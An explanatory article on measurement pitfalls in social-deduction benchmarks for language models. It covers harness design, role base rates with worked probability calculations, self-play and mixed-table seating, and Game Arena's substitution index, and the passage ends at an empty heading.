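# Measurement pitfalls in social-deduction benchmarks for language models

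## How hidden-role games are used to compare language models

In social-deduction games such as Werewolf, Mafia, Avalon and Among Us, players get secret roles, and an informed minority lies to stay hidden from an uninformed majority. The majority argues about who is lying, and everyone votes periodically. Since about 2023, researchers have run these games with large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) as players. They publish the win rates as evidence of how well each model deceives and detects deception.

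Games are used to compare language models partly for practical reasons. Fixed sets of exam questions become less useful as models approach full marks and the questions leak into training data. Open-ended conversation avoids both problems but has to be graded, and human and machine graders are inconsistent. A game needs no grader because its rules determine who won. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Game Arena* for a public platform on which models play chess, poker and Werewolf against each other. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) make it in *SOCIALGYM* for a collection of 22 social games, six of them with hidden roles. However, a win rate alone does not show why a side won.

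### One round of Werewolf

Game Arena, built by Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the data-science site Kaggle, uses an eight-player version of Werewolf. Two players are Werewolves and know each other's roles. The other six form the village: a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers, none of whom knows anyone else's role.

The round opens at night, when only the players with special powers act, each in secret. The Doctor goes first and picks one player to protect, but can't pick itself or the same player two nights in a row. The Seer picks a player and learns that player's role. Then the two Werewolves vote on a victim, and the second sees the first's vote before casting its own. The victim dies only if both Werewolves chose the same player and the Doctor didn't protect that player.

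In the morning, a program acting as moderator announces any death and reveals the dead player's role. The survivors then debate in turn, each speaking at most twice. A Seer who has inspected a Werewolf can say so and might get it voted out, but the other Werewolf then knows whom to kill next. The accused can always reply that it is the real Seer and the accuser is the Werewolf, and most players have no direct way to check either claim.

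After the debate, the players vote one after another. Whoever gets the most votes leaves the game, and the moderator reveals that player's role too. If the vote is tied, no one leaves. The next night phase then begins.

The village wins once it has removed both Werewolves. The Werewolves win at parity, when they are as numerous as the other players, because the village can then no longer outvote them. If every night brings a death and every day an exile, six against two becomes five against two after the first night, four against two after a mistaken exile, three against two after the second night, and two against two after a second mistaken exile. The village can therefore make only one wrong exile and still win, even if it catches a Werewolf on the first day.

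Other games also have a hidden minority, but the players do different things. In The Resistance and its variant Avalon, nobody dies. Players propose and approve teams for missions, and a spy on a team can secretly make the mission fail. Among Us is a video game in which crew members do tasks around a map while impostors kill those they catch alone, so a player's whereabouts become evidence. In Blood on the Clocktower, each player has a different power, dead players can still talk, and some players receive false information from the game itself.

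### What the harness does at each turn

A language model takes in text and returns text, so a separate program, called the harness, has to run the game. The harness deals the roles, keeps secret information hidden, prompts the models, reads their replies, counts the votes and determines what happens when a reply is unusable.

On each player's turn in Game Arena, the harness builds a prompt with four parts. The first gives the rules and the player's role and goal. The second gives the current state of the game: who is alive, how earlier votes went, and anything only that role knows, such as the Seer's findings. The third is a log of everything the player has observed, along with its own earlier reasoning. The fourth gives the current task, such as writing a message to the group or choosing a player to investigate. The model returns its reasoning, which no other player sees, and an action.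 The harness carries out the action, records it, and shows it to the players entitled to see it. If the harness still cannot parse the reply after several retries, the player forfeits the turn.

Even setup details that look routine can affect who wins, including the goal each player is given. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tell every model to put its team's victory above its own survival, because a Villager sometimes has to sacrifice itself to expose a Werewolf. Without that instruction, a model might reasonably try to stay alive.

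Benchmarks also differ in how they handle memory. When the log grows too long for a model to take in, Game Arena's harness keeps only the latest 75%. Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, has each model condense its own history into notes of limited size. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records a March 2026 fix for players that had accidentally erased their own memory by submitting an empty list. Such a player would seem very bad at working out hidden roles, mainly because it had lost its notes.

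Harnesses also differ in how they decide who speaks. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) has players bid to speak on a scale from 0 (content to listen) to 4 (must answer a direct address), and the highest bidder talks next. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* (Foaster.ai, 2025) allows each player at most one speech in each of three rounds a day, and the player must first label the speech as attack, defense or analysis. A model that tends to bid low can end up saying almost nothing in the first format, while the second gives it a chance to speak in every round.

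Instructions on how to think also affect how well models play. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, models must show that they have considered several possible role assignments before they act. Play improved markedly for all models once the harness required this, including those that already reason at length before answering. A win rate therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and win rates from different harnesses are not directly comparable.

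### The main benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in their harnesses and in their seating, meaning which models play in the same game. In team-against-team play, one model plays every role on one side and another model plays every role on the other. In self-play, one model plays every role. At a mixed table, players on the same side run on different models.

| Benchmark | Game | Seating | Number of games |
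|---|---|---|---|
| *Werewolf Arena* (2024) | Werewolf, 8 players | Team-against-team, plus some self-play | 100 |
| Foaster.ai (2025) | Werewolf, 6 players, with a Witch and an elected mayor | Team-against-team | 210 |
| Game Arena (2026) | Werewolf, 8 players | Mixed tables | 31,472 |
| SocialGym (2026) | Six hidden-role games, 4 to 6 players, including Werewolf and Resistance | Team-against-team | 1,620 (270 of each game) |
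| Clocktower Radio (2026) | Blood on the Clocktower, 8 players | Team-against-team, in mirrored pairs of games | At least 1,560 |

Werewolf benchmarks use different rules. Foaster.ai's version has a mayor who breaks ties and a Witch with one potion that saves a player and one that kills. Game Arena's version has neither, so doing well at one doesn't show that a model would do well at the other.

### From wins to skills

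Researchers treat wins on the minority side as evidence of skill at deception and wins on the majority side as evidence of skill at detecting it. Werewolves know which side every player is on, and they must lie to avoid suspicion and steer the vote toward innocent players. Villagers start with almost no knowledge and win only by finding the werewolves. Foaster.ai therefore publishes one rating for a model as a werewolf, which it takes to measure manipulation, and another as a villager, which it takes to measure resistance to manipulation.

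There is decent evidence that conversation decides many of these games. When He and colleagues replayed 270 Werewolf games with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion phase, the Werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. Villages run by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini went from winning 96% of their games to 30%. To test whether those villages had merely lost the chance to think aloud before voting, the researchers replaced the discussion with a private reasoning turn, and GPT-5-mini's villages still won only 22%. Removing discussion also shrank the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated models by about two thirds.

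This result shows that talk matters, but the talk that matters need not involve lying or catching lies. In the silent games, the Seer could not share what it had found. It still voted for a Werewolf 60% of the time, while the other villagers' rate fell from 53% to 40%, about what random voting would give. Much of the village's gain from discussion therefore comes from honest players sharing information with each other. A model that shares and uses this information well can win as a villager even if it is mediocre at spotting liars.

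A model can win a hidden-role game because it plays part of the game badly. In Insider, another of SocialGym's games, players find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions and then try to identify the one player who already knew it. In games where the group found the word, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the ten models tested, caught the Insider 76% of the time, while GPT-5-mini, the strongest overall, did so 26% of the time. He and colleagues attribute this to the small model's questions, which were so poor that the Insider usually had to name the word itself. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so a correct guess did not reveal the Insider. Using these percentages to compare the two models' detection skill would rank them in the wrong order.

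Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, objects more generally that every suspicious cue in a two-sided game points toward the same hidden team, so a model that is good at recognizing suspicious language can score well without working out what its opponents want. Mittal adds a Jester, a third party who wins if the others vote it out, so that acting suspiciously is no longer a reliable sign of a Werewolf. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, in *WOLF*, instead measure the production and detection of deception separately within Werewolf. Both designs are meant to address the problem that a game's final result mixes several abilities.

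### What a single win depends on

Suppose a model plays a Werewolf and its side wins. Its skill at deception may have contributed. So may any of the following:

- The rules. Small changes, such as what happens after a tied vote or whom the Doctor may protect, shift the balance between the sides.
- The side the model drew. If Werewolves win more often than villages under these rules, a model gains from being a Werewolf more often.
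- Its teammates. At a mixed table a second Werewolf run by another model may have done the persuading, or may have nearly thrown the game away.
- Its opponents. Foaster.ai describes a village run by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in which the Seer correctly named a Werewolf on the first day. The other villagers asked for concrete evidence and voted out the Seer. Werewolves do not need to be brilliant to beat that village.
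- Unusable replies. A villager whose vote the harness could not read may have cost the village an exile.
- False beliefs about the game. A player who misremembers yesterday's vote can accuse the wrong person in complete sincerity. Foaster.ai reports that one model, xAI's grok-4-fast-reasoning, does well as a Werewolf partly by exploiting facts that its opponents have misremembered.
- Luck. On the first night of the eight-player game, a Seer choosing at random finds a Werewolf two times in seven, and Werewolves choosing at random attack the Seer one time in six. All of this happens before anyone has said a word.

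A comparison between two models is sound only if everything on this list is equal for both, or if the analysis corrects for the differences. Otherwise, equally skilled models can get different win rates. For example, suppose two equally skilled models each play 40 games under rules that give the village 60% of wins. If the first is a Werewolf in 30 games and the second in only 10, the first would win 18 games on average (45%) and the second 22 (55%).

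Some of this is easy to fix by having each model play both sides. In *Werewolf Arena*, each model in a pairing played five games as the Werewolves and five as the village. Clocktower Radio plays every match twice with the same roles and the teams swapped, and since April 2026 it has used the same random seed for both games so that they start from the same setup. At tables that mix several models, a model's teammates change from game to game, so the rating method has to separate its contribution from theirs. No way of assigning seats removes luck, and the only remedy is to play enough games for it to average out.

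It is harder to decide whether unusable replies and false beliefs should count against a model, because they come from the model itself. They should count if the comparison is about which model wins more games of Werewolf under a given harness, since a player that cannot submit a vote is a bad player. But most published comparisons make claims about deception. If a model playing a Werewolf loses because its replies lacked a closing bracket, the loss shows a formatting problem and is very little evidence of how well the model lies.

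## Finding the base rate for each role

As of May 2026, GPT-5.5 had won 48% of its Clocktower Radio games on the Evil team, the hidden minority, and MiniMax M2.7 had won 49% of its games on the Good team, the majority. These win rates are almost the same, but Evil teams had won only 40% of all games on the site (629 of 1,560), while Good teams had won 60%. GPT-5.5 was therefore 8 points above the average for its side, and MiniMax M2.7 was 11 points below.

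A win rate therefore means little without a base rate, which is how often that side wins under the same rules when the models are equally skilled. The easiest way to estimate one is to average over all games, as above, but that average depends on which models are included. If several models that are poor at finding liars join the leaderboard, Evil's average rises and every good liar looks less impressive, even though the rules haven't changed. To avoid this, a researcher can work out how often each side wins when everyone plays at random, or have a single model play both sides.

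### Random votes in an eight-player game

A simple example is eight-player Werewolf with two Werewolves, six ordinary Villagers, and no Seer or Doctor. Starting with the first night, the Werewolves kill one Villager each night, and the group exiles one survivor at random each day. As in Game Arena, the Werewolves win when there are as many of them as Villagers.

After the first night, two Werewolves and five Villagers remain, so the first exile removes a Werewolf with probability 2/7 and a Villager with probability 5/7.

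- **A Werewolf goes first.** After the next night, one Werewolf and four Villagers remain. The second exile finds the Werewolf with probability 1/5. If it misses, another Villager dies, and the third exile picks one of three players, so it succeeds with probability 1/3. Another miss leaves one against one, and the Werewolf wins. The village's chance from here is 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/3) = 7/15.
- **A Villager goes first.** After the next night, two Werewolves and three Villagers remain. The second exile has to find a Werewolf (probability 2/5), because a miss leaves two against two. One more Villager then dies, and the third exile has to succeed as well (probability 1/3). The village's chance from here is 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.

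Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the village's overall chance:

(2/7 × 7/15) + (5/7 × 2/15) = 24/105 = 8/35, or about 23%.

Under these rules, if everyone votes at random, the Werewolves win 77% of games and the village wins 23%. A village that wins 35% of its games is therefore winning about one and a half times as often as chance, while Werewolves that win 70% are doing worse than chance.

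Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, turned this reasoning into a general formula. (Mafia is Werewolf under another name.) Let w(n, m) be the mafia's chance of winning when a day begins with n players, m of them mafia. Then

w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

The first term covers a mistaken exile and the second a correct one. A night kill follows either exile, so the number of players falls by two. The mafia's chance is 0 once it has no members left and 1 once it outnumbers everyone else. For seven players and two mafia, the formula gives 27/35, which matches the calculation above.

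The base rate is also sensitive to details of the rules. If the eight-player game opens with a vote instead of a night kill, the formula gives the village a 5/32 (16%) chance of winning, down from 23%, even though the village has an extra member at the first vote. The extra member doesn't let the village survive any more mistakes, and it makes each vote harder because the village is choosing among eight, six and four players instead of seven, five and three.

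The rule for ending the game matters even more. Migdał's version has no parity rule and continues until one side is gone, so a last Werewolf and a last Villager settle their tied vote by chance. The village then wins 29/64 (45%) of the games that open with a vote, almost three times as many as under the parity rule. Changing one line of the harness can therefore shift the base rate by more than most of the differences between models that benchmarks report. The ending makes no difference when a night kill comes first, because every vote then has an odd number of players.

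### Perfect play and the effect of a Seer

Random voting is a stronger baseline than it sounds. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved in *Mafia* that, when there are no special roles, neither side can improve on it against a perfect opponent. The villagers can force a random exile by having every player announce a number at the same moment and using the sum to pick a player. Because villagers are the majority, they can exile that player by all voting the same way. The Werewolves can hold the village to the rate it would get from random voting by behaving exactly as villagers would.

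So the village also wins 23% of games when both sides play perfectly. If a village of language models wins more often than that, its Werewolves must be giving themselves away somehow, which is what a deception benchmark tries to detect. But the proof depends on players announcing their numbers simultaneously. In most harnesses they speak in turn, so a Werewolf that speaks last could choose its number to steer the sum.

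For large games, Braverman and colleagues found that the two sides have comparable chances when the mafia's size is on the order of the square root of the number of players. In their simulations, the chances were even when the mafia's size was about 0.64 times the square root. A game with 100 players is thus roughly even with six mafia members, and one with 400 players is roughly even with about 13. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, objected that their theorem as stated did not establish this conclusion, but proved bounds that support it.

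Small games are harder to balance because adding a single Werewolf changes the odds so much. With seven players at the first vote, one Werewolf wins 46% of random games and two win 77%. A designer who wants two Werewolves in a game this size has to help the village in some other way, such as by adding special roles.

Adding a single detective, the equivalent of a Seer, greatly changes the balance of the game. Braverman and colleagues proved that, with one detective, the mafia needs to be a fixed share of all players to have a comparable chance of winning, however large the game. The detective's most valuable knowledge is who is innocent. In their strategy, the detective secretly sends a list of confirmed citizens to the people on it, then asks the group to vote the detective out, because the role is revealed on elimination and proves that the list is genuine. The listed citizens can then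 vote as a bloc. This result describes very large games and gives no percentage for an eight-player game, but it shows why a base rate for plain Werewolf doesn't apply to a version with a Seer.

### Game Arena's four rule sets

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed Game Arena's Werewolf. In pilot games under standard rules, the village won far too often because the Seer announced its role at once and the Doctor protected it every night. The Werewolves could not kill the Seer, so it could inspect another player each night.

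Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, then played all eight seats in 500 games under each of four rule sets. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, ranges computed so that 95% of them would contain the true value if the experiment were repeated many times.

| Rule set | Speaking and voting order | Tied vote, day or night | Doctor may protect itself | Doctor may protect the same player on consecutive nights | Village win rate |
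|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random starting player | Removes a player at random | Yes | Yes | 73.4% ± 3.9 |
| No self-protection | Random starting player | Removes a player at random | No | Yes | 72.4% ± 3.9 |
| Fixed order | Fixed | Removes no one | No | Yes | 60.6% ± 4.3 |
| Adopted | Starting player rotates | Removes no one | No | No | 56.7% ± 4.3 |

Together the changes cut the village's win rate by almost 17 points. But the partnership between the Seer and the Doctor seems to explain less of this drop than Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest. The largest drop, about 12 points, came with the third rule set, which still let the Doctor guard the Seer every night. The last rule set banned this and introduced the rotating order, and the rate fell by 4 points. With 500 games per rule set, a 4-point difference could easily be chance.

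The new tie rule may have caused much of the difference. A tied day vote used to lead to a random exile, which might remove a Werewolf, but now no one is exiled. The Werewolves know each other and can vote together to force a tie. This explanation is a guess, because the third rule set also changed the speaking and voting order, and no rule set changed the tie rule alone.

### What random play and self-play each measure

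The village wins 23% of plain eight-player Werewolf games under random play and 57% of self-play games in the version Game Arena adopted. Much of that gap comes from things other than the rules, because the self-play figure depends on how well Gemini 3 Pro plays as a villager and as a Werewolf, as well as on the Seer and the Doctor.

A random-play baseline excludes the models' skill and takes little compute, because scripted players need no model calls. Ten thousand simulated games estimate the base rate to within about one percentage point. For most benchmarks, simulation is also the only practical way to find the base rate, because Migdał's formula does not cover special roles or votes that remove no one.

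Random play is also a limited baseline, because it shows only how the rules affect players who ignore everything they learn. A random Seer inspects a Werewolf and then votes as if it had seen nothing. The baseline therefore misses most of the Seer's value to the village, and a village that beats it may have done so only by listening to its Seer.

There is also more than one way to play at random. Suppose a player can vote for any of five others or abstain. If it chooses evenly among the six options, it abstains one time in six. If it first chooses evenly between voting and abstaining, then picks a target, it abstains half the time. He et al. use the two-stage method in SocialGym whenever an action comes in many variants, and they warn that their random player's results depend on how it picks its moves.

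Chance rates matter for single decisions as well as whole games. In Spyfall, one player does not know a location that the others share, and the others try to vote that player out. When the small model Qwen3-4B played on the majority side, 41% of its votes were for the Spy, which was not reliably better than the 36% to 39% expected from random voting. In Resistance, 29% of the mission teams it proposed were free of Spies, which was reliably better than the 18% to 26% expected from random proposals. The evidence that Qwen3-4B can find hidden players at all is therefore stronger in Resistance, even though its raw percentage is higher in Spyfall.

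In self-play, by contrast, the players use the Seer's findings, talk to each other and follow sensible strategies, so the result is closer to how the game goes in practice. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose it because nobody can compute perfect play for a game conducted in ordinary language. They expected the rates to vary with the model and used them only to compare rule sets. Even that comparison might change with another model, because a model that never paired the Seer with the Doctor would lose little when the rules forbade it.

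He and colleagues show how much self-play rates can vary. They had each of ten models play both sides of five hidden-role games, usually 60 times per game. The table gives the minority side's win rate.

| Game | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf (6 players) | 37% (GPT-5-mini) | 62.5% | 90% (Gemma3-12B) |
| Resistance | 15% (Qwen3-1.7B) | 67.5% | 100% (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| Spyfall | 20% (Qwen3-32B) | 32.5% | 62% (Qwen2.5-3B) |
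| Chameleon | 90% (Qwen2.5-3B) | 93% | 100% (three models) |
| Undercover | 0% (GPT-4o) | 17.5% | 67% (Gemma3-4B) |

Chameleon favors the minority whichever model plays it, but whether Werewolf and Resistance do depends on the model. Testing their balance with GPT-5-mini would lead to the opposite conclusion from testing it with Gemma3-12B. Self-play win rates also don't predict results against other opponents. GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 37% of games in self-play but 89% against the other models.

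### How far the two sides differ in SocialGym

For each of the six hidden-role games, He and colleagues also gave every model two Elo ratings, one for its games on the minority side and one for its games on the majority side. A 100-point lead in Elo corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. The two ratings were more than 100 points apart in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game. The median gap was 190 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 75%. The Werewolves' advantage in the random eight-player game above is equivalent to 211 Elo points, so the rules alone can produce a gap of this size.

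Some of these gaps are noise, because each model played only 27 games per side in each kind of game, too few for a precise rating. By a rough calculation, if every model were equally good on both sides of a perfectly balanced game, chance alone would still push about 18 of the 60 gaps past 100 points. That is far fewer than the actual 37, but it is a reason not to read much into any single gap.

To separate the models' skill from the advantage the rules give each role, He et al. subtracted the rating gap that appears when every player moves at random. In Werewolf, eight of the ten models had a higher rating as Werewolves than as villagers. After the subtraction, the average gap was 23 points in the villagers' favor, so the higher raw ratings are not good evidence of a general talent for deception. In Spyfall, all ten models had a lower rating as the Spy, but random Spies do so badly that,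 on average, the models did 169 points better than random play predicts.

Resistance is balanced under random play, so the rating gaps between its roles come from the models. The gaps range from 220 points in favor of the majority side, for GPT-5-mini, to 447 in favor of the Spies, for Qwen2.5-3B. A large gap in favor of the minority can mean that a model is very bad at detection rather than especially good at deception. Qwen2.5-3B's rating as a Spy was 1050, slightly below GPT-5-mini's 1076. On the majority side, Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest rating of the ten models (603) and GPT-5-mini had the highest (1296).

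Chameleon shows a similar problem. Four Citizens know a secret word, and a fifth player, the Chameleon, has to pretend to know it. All ten models were rated higher as the Chameleon than as Citizens, by 52 to 540 points. Random play already gives the Chameleon a 200-point lead, and the models add 138 points on average. Those extra points may not come from good bluffing, because Citizens often say the word. GPT-5-mini's Citizens named it during the discussion in 70% of their games. A Chameleon who is caught still gets to guess the word, and guessed correctly 63% of the time when a Citizen had named it then, compared with 15% when no one had.

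In Undercover, most players receive the same word and two receive a different one, but nobody knows at first which group they belong to. Random play slightly favors the two Undercovers, yet the models did 282 points better on the majority side than random play predicts. Here too, most of the variation is on one side. Majority ratings range from 815 to 1521, while Undercover ratings range only from 781 to 995. The game therefore distinguishes models by how well they find the odd ones out, but provides little evidence about which of them hides best.

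Subtracting random play removes an advantage that the rules give to one side. But the gap is still the difference between two ratings, so a reader needs both to tell whether a model is unusually good on one side or unusually bad on the other.

### When pooling the sides misleads

Many tables give only one overall win rate per model, which favors whichever model played the stronger side more often. Suppose two equally skilled models each win 40% of their games as a Werewolf and 60% as a villager, the same split as in Clocktower Radio's totals. If the first is a Werewolf in half of its games and the second in a quarter, their overall rates are 50% and 55%. This error can even reverse a real difference. If the first model's win rate were 3 points higher in both roles, its overall rate would be 53%, still below the second model's 55%.

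The error equals the difference in the share of games played as a Werewolf multiplied by the difference between the two sides' win rates, here 0.25 × 20 = 5 points. The error is larger when the game is less balanced. Under Game Arena's standard rules, the village won 73.4% of self-play games, so the same difference in role share would produce an error of almost 12 points.

Dealing the roles at random does not prevent this when there are few games. In an eight-player game with two Werewolves, a model that plays one seat in each of 40 games will be a Werewolf ten times on average, but five or fifteen times would not be unusual. Two models at those extremes would have Werewolf shares 25 percentage points apart, as in the example. Over thousands of games, each model's share gets close to one quarter.

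Fixing the counts in advance is better. SocialGym schedules each pair of models to swap sides for half of their games, and the mirrored games on Clocktower Radio have the same effect. If the games are already over and the results are available by role, taking the unweighted average of each model's win rates on the two sides is enough. In the example, both models then score 50%.

Equal numbers of Good and Evil games make an overall figure fair, but it can still hide differences in skill at deception, which a deception benchmark is supposed to measure. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same overall rating on Clocktower Radio, 1691 and 1684. Gemini had won 81% of its games as Good and 45% as Evil, while DeepSeek had won 67% and 63%. A reader comparing the two models as deceivers would want the Evil win rates, which are 18 points apart.

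Reporting by role also allows some comparisons without the base rate. If one model wins 50% of its games as a Werewolf and another wins 40% against the same opponents under the same rules, any advantage the rules give Werewolves is the same for both. Separate ratings for each side, such as those in *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, make this kind of comparison possible. Claiming that a model plays better than chance, or that it deceives better than it detects deception, still requires the base rate.

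## Choosing which models share a table

A model's win rate can depend heavily on its opponents. In SocialGym, GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 89% of their games against other models but only 37% in self-play.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini plays erratically. Its villages are also very strong, and lost only one of 27 games to other models' Werewolves. A rough calculation shows what to expect when its two sides meet:

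- GPT-5-mini's Werewolves won 24 games and lost 3 against other models' villages, so their odds were 8 to 1.
- Its villages won 26 games and lost 1, so their odds were 26 to 1.
- When the other models played each other, the Werewolves' odds were about 1.4 to 1. Both of the records above include this ordinary advantage, and it should count only once.

The Werewolves' odds in self-play should therefore be about 8 ÷ 26 ÷ 1.4, or 0.22 to 1, which is an 18% win rate. The actual rate was twice that, but a single game can change the estimate a lot. If GPT-5-mini's villages had lost two games instead of one, the estimate would have been 31%.

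He and colleagues also checked whether their overall ratings depend on which opponents a model faces. They sorted each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups, then compared its win rate against each group with the rate its Elo rating predicts. The two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. When they recalculated each model's rating separately against strong, middling and weak opponents, it changed by only 8 Elo points on average.

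Both results can be true because a rating, unlike a raw win rate, corrects for opponent strength. GPT-5-mini's Werewolves can play equally well in both settings and still win far less often against a much better village.

However, the rating check is weaker evidence about Werewolf than it looks. It combines both sides of each game across 18 games, only six of which have hidden roles. If a model did better than predicted as a Werewolf and worse than predicted as a villager, the errors could cancel out. He and colleagues also compared the predictions with the same results they had used to fit the ratings. For GPT-5-mini, every opponent was in the weaker group, so its one comparison (68% predicted, 68% actual) covers its whole record. The fitting procedure makes those two numbers agree almost automatically.

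The choice of opponents and teammates therefore has to match the question. There are four common designs:

| Seating | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | How a change in the rules or the prompt affects one model | Cannot rank models |
| Team-against-team play | Which model makes the stronger team | Teammates share the same habits |
| Mixed table | How well a model does with varied teammates | One seat has little effect on the result |
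| Fixed opponents | How different models do against the same opposition | Rewards whatever happens to beat those opponents |

### Self-play

In self-play, every game gives the model one win and one loss, so its overall win rate is 50% however well it plays. How often each side wins helps show whether the game is balanced, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of skill.

*AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example. Avalon adds two roles to The Resistance. Merlin is a good player who knows who is evil, and the Assassin is an evil player who can still win after three successful missions by correctly naming Merlin. With GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in every seat, the evil side won 50 of 60 games. These wins are poor evidence of skill at deception, because the evil players often revealed that they were evil, despite instructions not to. The good side was apparently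 too weak to take advantage of this.

Self-play is much better for comparing two versions of the same model. He and colleagues used it to test written strategy advice. They gave the advice to every player on one side, left the other side unchanged, and compared the results with ordinary self-play from the same starting deals. GPT-5-mini wrote a Werewolf playbook after reading the records of ten of its own games, and werewolves with this playbook won 67% of 60 games, up from 37%.

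Another playbook, which GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone and then revised twice, lowered both sides' win rates, the Werewolves' to 18% and the village's from 63% to 40%. The playbook recommended announcing a vote against someone to see who would defend that player. Werewolves who followed this advice attracted suspicion, and the villagers cast 82% of their votes against them.

Because the same model played both sides, differences between models cannot explain these changes. But the experiment doesn't show whether the good playbook would help against a different model's village.

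### Team-against-team play

With one model on each side, as in SocialGym, Foaster and Clocktower Radio, it is clear which model gets credit for a win.

Teammates running on the same model may coordinate unusually well because they reason alike. Foaster describes two Grok 4 Werewolves that act almost as one player. In one game, the Seer, played by GPT-OSS-120B, correctly accused one of them. The accused Werewolf then claimed to be the Seer and accused the real one. Its partner immediately backed the story, and the remaining villager helped them vote out the Seer.

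Similar behavior gave away two Grok 4 Werewolves playing against a village of Qwen3 models. In the election for mayor, one Werewolf received only two votes, its own and its partner's. The villagers noticed this, and also that the two Werewolves defended each other whenever someone questioned either one. They voted one out, and the Witch poisoned the other the next night.

These stories show that coordination can affect a game in either direction, but they don't show that identical reasoning caused the coordination. Foaster's Werewolves share a private chat at night, so they may have agreed on a plan there. A better test would be to pair a Grok 4 Werewolf with partners run by other models, keep the village the same, and see whether the coordination disappears.

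Villagers who reason alike can also repeat each other's opinions. In SocialGym's Insider game, one Qwen3-1.7B player made an accusation and its teammates copied it word for word. Their votes looked like agreement among several players but contained little more information than a single vote. The copying happened to help because the accusation was correct, but nobody would have objected if it had been wrong.

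A team-against-team result therefore supports the claim that a team of one model beats a team of another, but it is weaker evidence that adding one copy of the winning model to a mixed group would help.

### Mirrored games

Giving each model the same number of games on each side doesn't remove the luck of the deal, because one model may play Evil more often than the other in setups that strongly favor Evil.

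Mirrored games, such as those on Clocktower Radio, reduce this luck by having the two models swap teams and replay the same setup. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use the same method for poker in Game Arena, where two models play each shuffled deck twice, switching seats in between.

To see how much this can help, suppose two equally skilled models play a two-game match, swapping sides after the first game. Half of all setups give Evil a 10% chance of winning and the other half 70%, so Evil wins 40% of games overall.

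One model wins both games in 48% of matches when the two games use unrelated setups, but in only 30% when they share a setup. The models are equally good, so all of these double wins are luck. Sharing a setup would let the benchmark reach the same precision with about 38% fewer games. However, if every setup gave Evil the same 40% chance of winning, sharing a setup would save no games beyond those saved by swapping sides.

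What the two games share also matters. In Blood on the Clocktower, the Drunk is a Good player who is told a false role. According to Clocktower Radio's changelog, the Drunk has had the same false role in both games only since April 15, 2026. The shared random seed followed two days later, so earlier pairs swapped the teams but removed less of the luck.

A mirrored match mainly removes an advantage that one model would otherwise have before anyone makes a decision. The games can still diverge as soon as a player acts differently, so the conversations may differ and one team may face harder decisions than the other.

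### Giving credit at a mixed table

Mixed tables show how a model performs when some of its teammates are different models. But teammates win or lose together, so it is hard to tell how much each player contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose replacing all six villagers with a better model raises the village's win rate by 30 percentage points. If the six seats contribute equally, replacing one villager raises it by 5 points. The number of games needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detecting the 5-point difference takes about 36 times as many games as detecting the 30-point one. If 40 games were enough for the full team, a single seat would need about 1,440.

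If the contributions of the seats simply add up, a full leaderboard of mixed games needs about six times as many games as a team-against-team leaderboard, not 36 times as many. Each mixed game can test six models as villagers at once, whereas a team-against-team game tests only one.

In practice, the players' contributions probably don't simply add up. A Seer who finds a Werewolf but explains it badly may lose the game for the village, while a quiet ordinary Villager may make no difference. One persuasive player might also provide most of the benefit of a whole team of persuasive players.

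Game Arena's results are consistent with most individual seats having only a small effect on who wins. The best and worst models were only about seven percentage points of win rate apart on its main Werewolf rating. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues needed many games to separate the models, and they list fair credit assignment among the open problems.

### Game Arena's substitution index

To measure how good each model is as a teammate, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing one model with another. They grouped the models in each game by role. The two Werewolves form one group, the four ordinary Villagers form another, and the Seer and the Doctor are each a group of one.

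Let V(C) be the share of games that group C wins. The substitution index for models a and b is

S(a, b) = (1/N) × Σ [V(C) − V(C with b in place of a)],

where the sum covers all N groups that contain a. If a group contains two copies of a, only one of them is replaced.

For example, suppose Werewolves A and C win 46% of their games together, while B and C win 40%. Replacing A with B lowers the pair's win rate by 6 percentage points. The index averages this difference over all of A's possible partners, including another copy of A. It can therefore reflect whether a model works well with itself, which matters for interpreting team-against-team results.

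The published formula has the opposite sign from its explanation. In the formula, a positive value means that the group did better with a, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues interpret a positive value as a reason to replace a with b. The error is probably in the formula, because their interpretation of the results agrees with their other rankings.

Under that interpretation, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team in every role, whichever model it replaced. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 also helped, except when they replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Both Grok models and GPT-5 mini usually made their teams worse. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended more on the role.

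The index is less informative about teamwork in some roles than in others. Since there is only one Seer, the index for Seers is the difference between two models' win rates in that role. It doesn't separate the Seer's contribution from that of the Doctor, the Villagers or the opposing Werewolves. The other players' effects should average out over enough randomly assigned games, but the calculation doesn't correct for them.

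For ordinary Villagers, the problem is that eight models can form 330 different groups of four if repeats are allowed. Spread evenly over those groups, Game Arena's 31,472 games would come to only about 95 per group, which is too few to conclude much about any one combination. The index is more reliable than a single group's win rate because it averages over many groups.

### Why the analysis of pairs was inconclusive

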